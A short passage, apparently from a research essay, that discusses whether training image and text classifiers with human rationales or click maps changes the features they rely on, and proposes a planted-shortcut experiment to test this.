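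Knights ran no masking test either, but it did report results on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects against varied backgrounds. If the tuned network had come to rely much less on backgrounds, its accuracy there might have improved, but it didn't. The cross-domain test that Kamp and colleagues used for text also tests behaviour, and BERT's gain is some evidence that its decision rule changed. Replacing topic words in the test texts and comparing BERT with and without rationales would test that directly.

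Planting a shortcut would show most clearly whether training with click maps changes the features a network relies on. Researchers could add a tag to most of the dog photographs in a training set, then train one network on labels alone, one on labels and click maps, and one on labels and shuffled click maps. They would then test each network on pictures of other animals with the tag added. If the first network classified 90% of these pictures as dogs and the second classified 88% as dogs, the click maps would have barely reduced reliance on the tag, even if the second network's saliency map no longer highlighted it.
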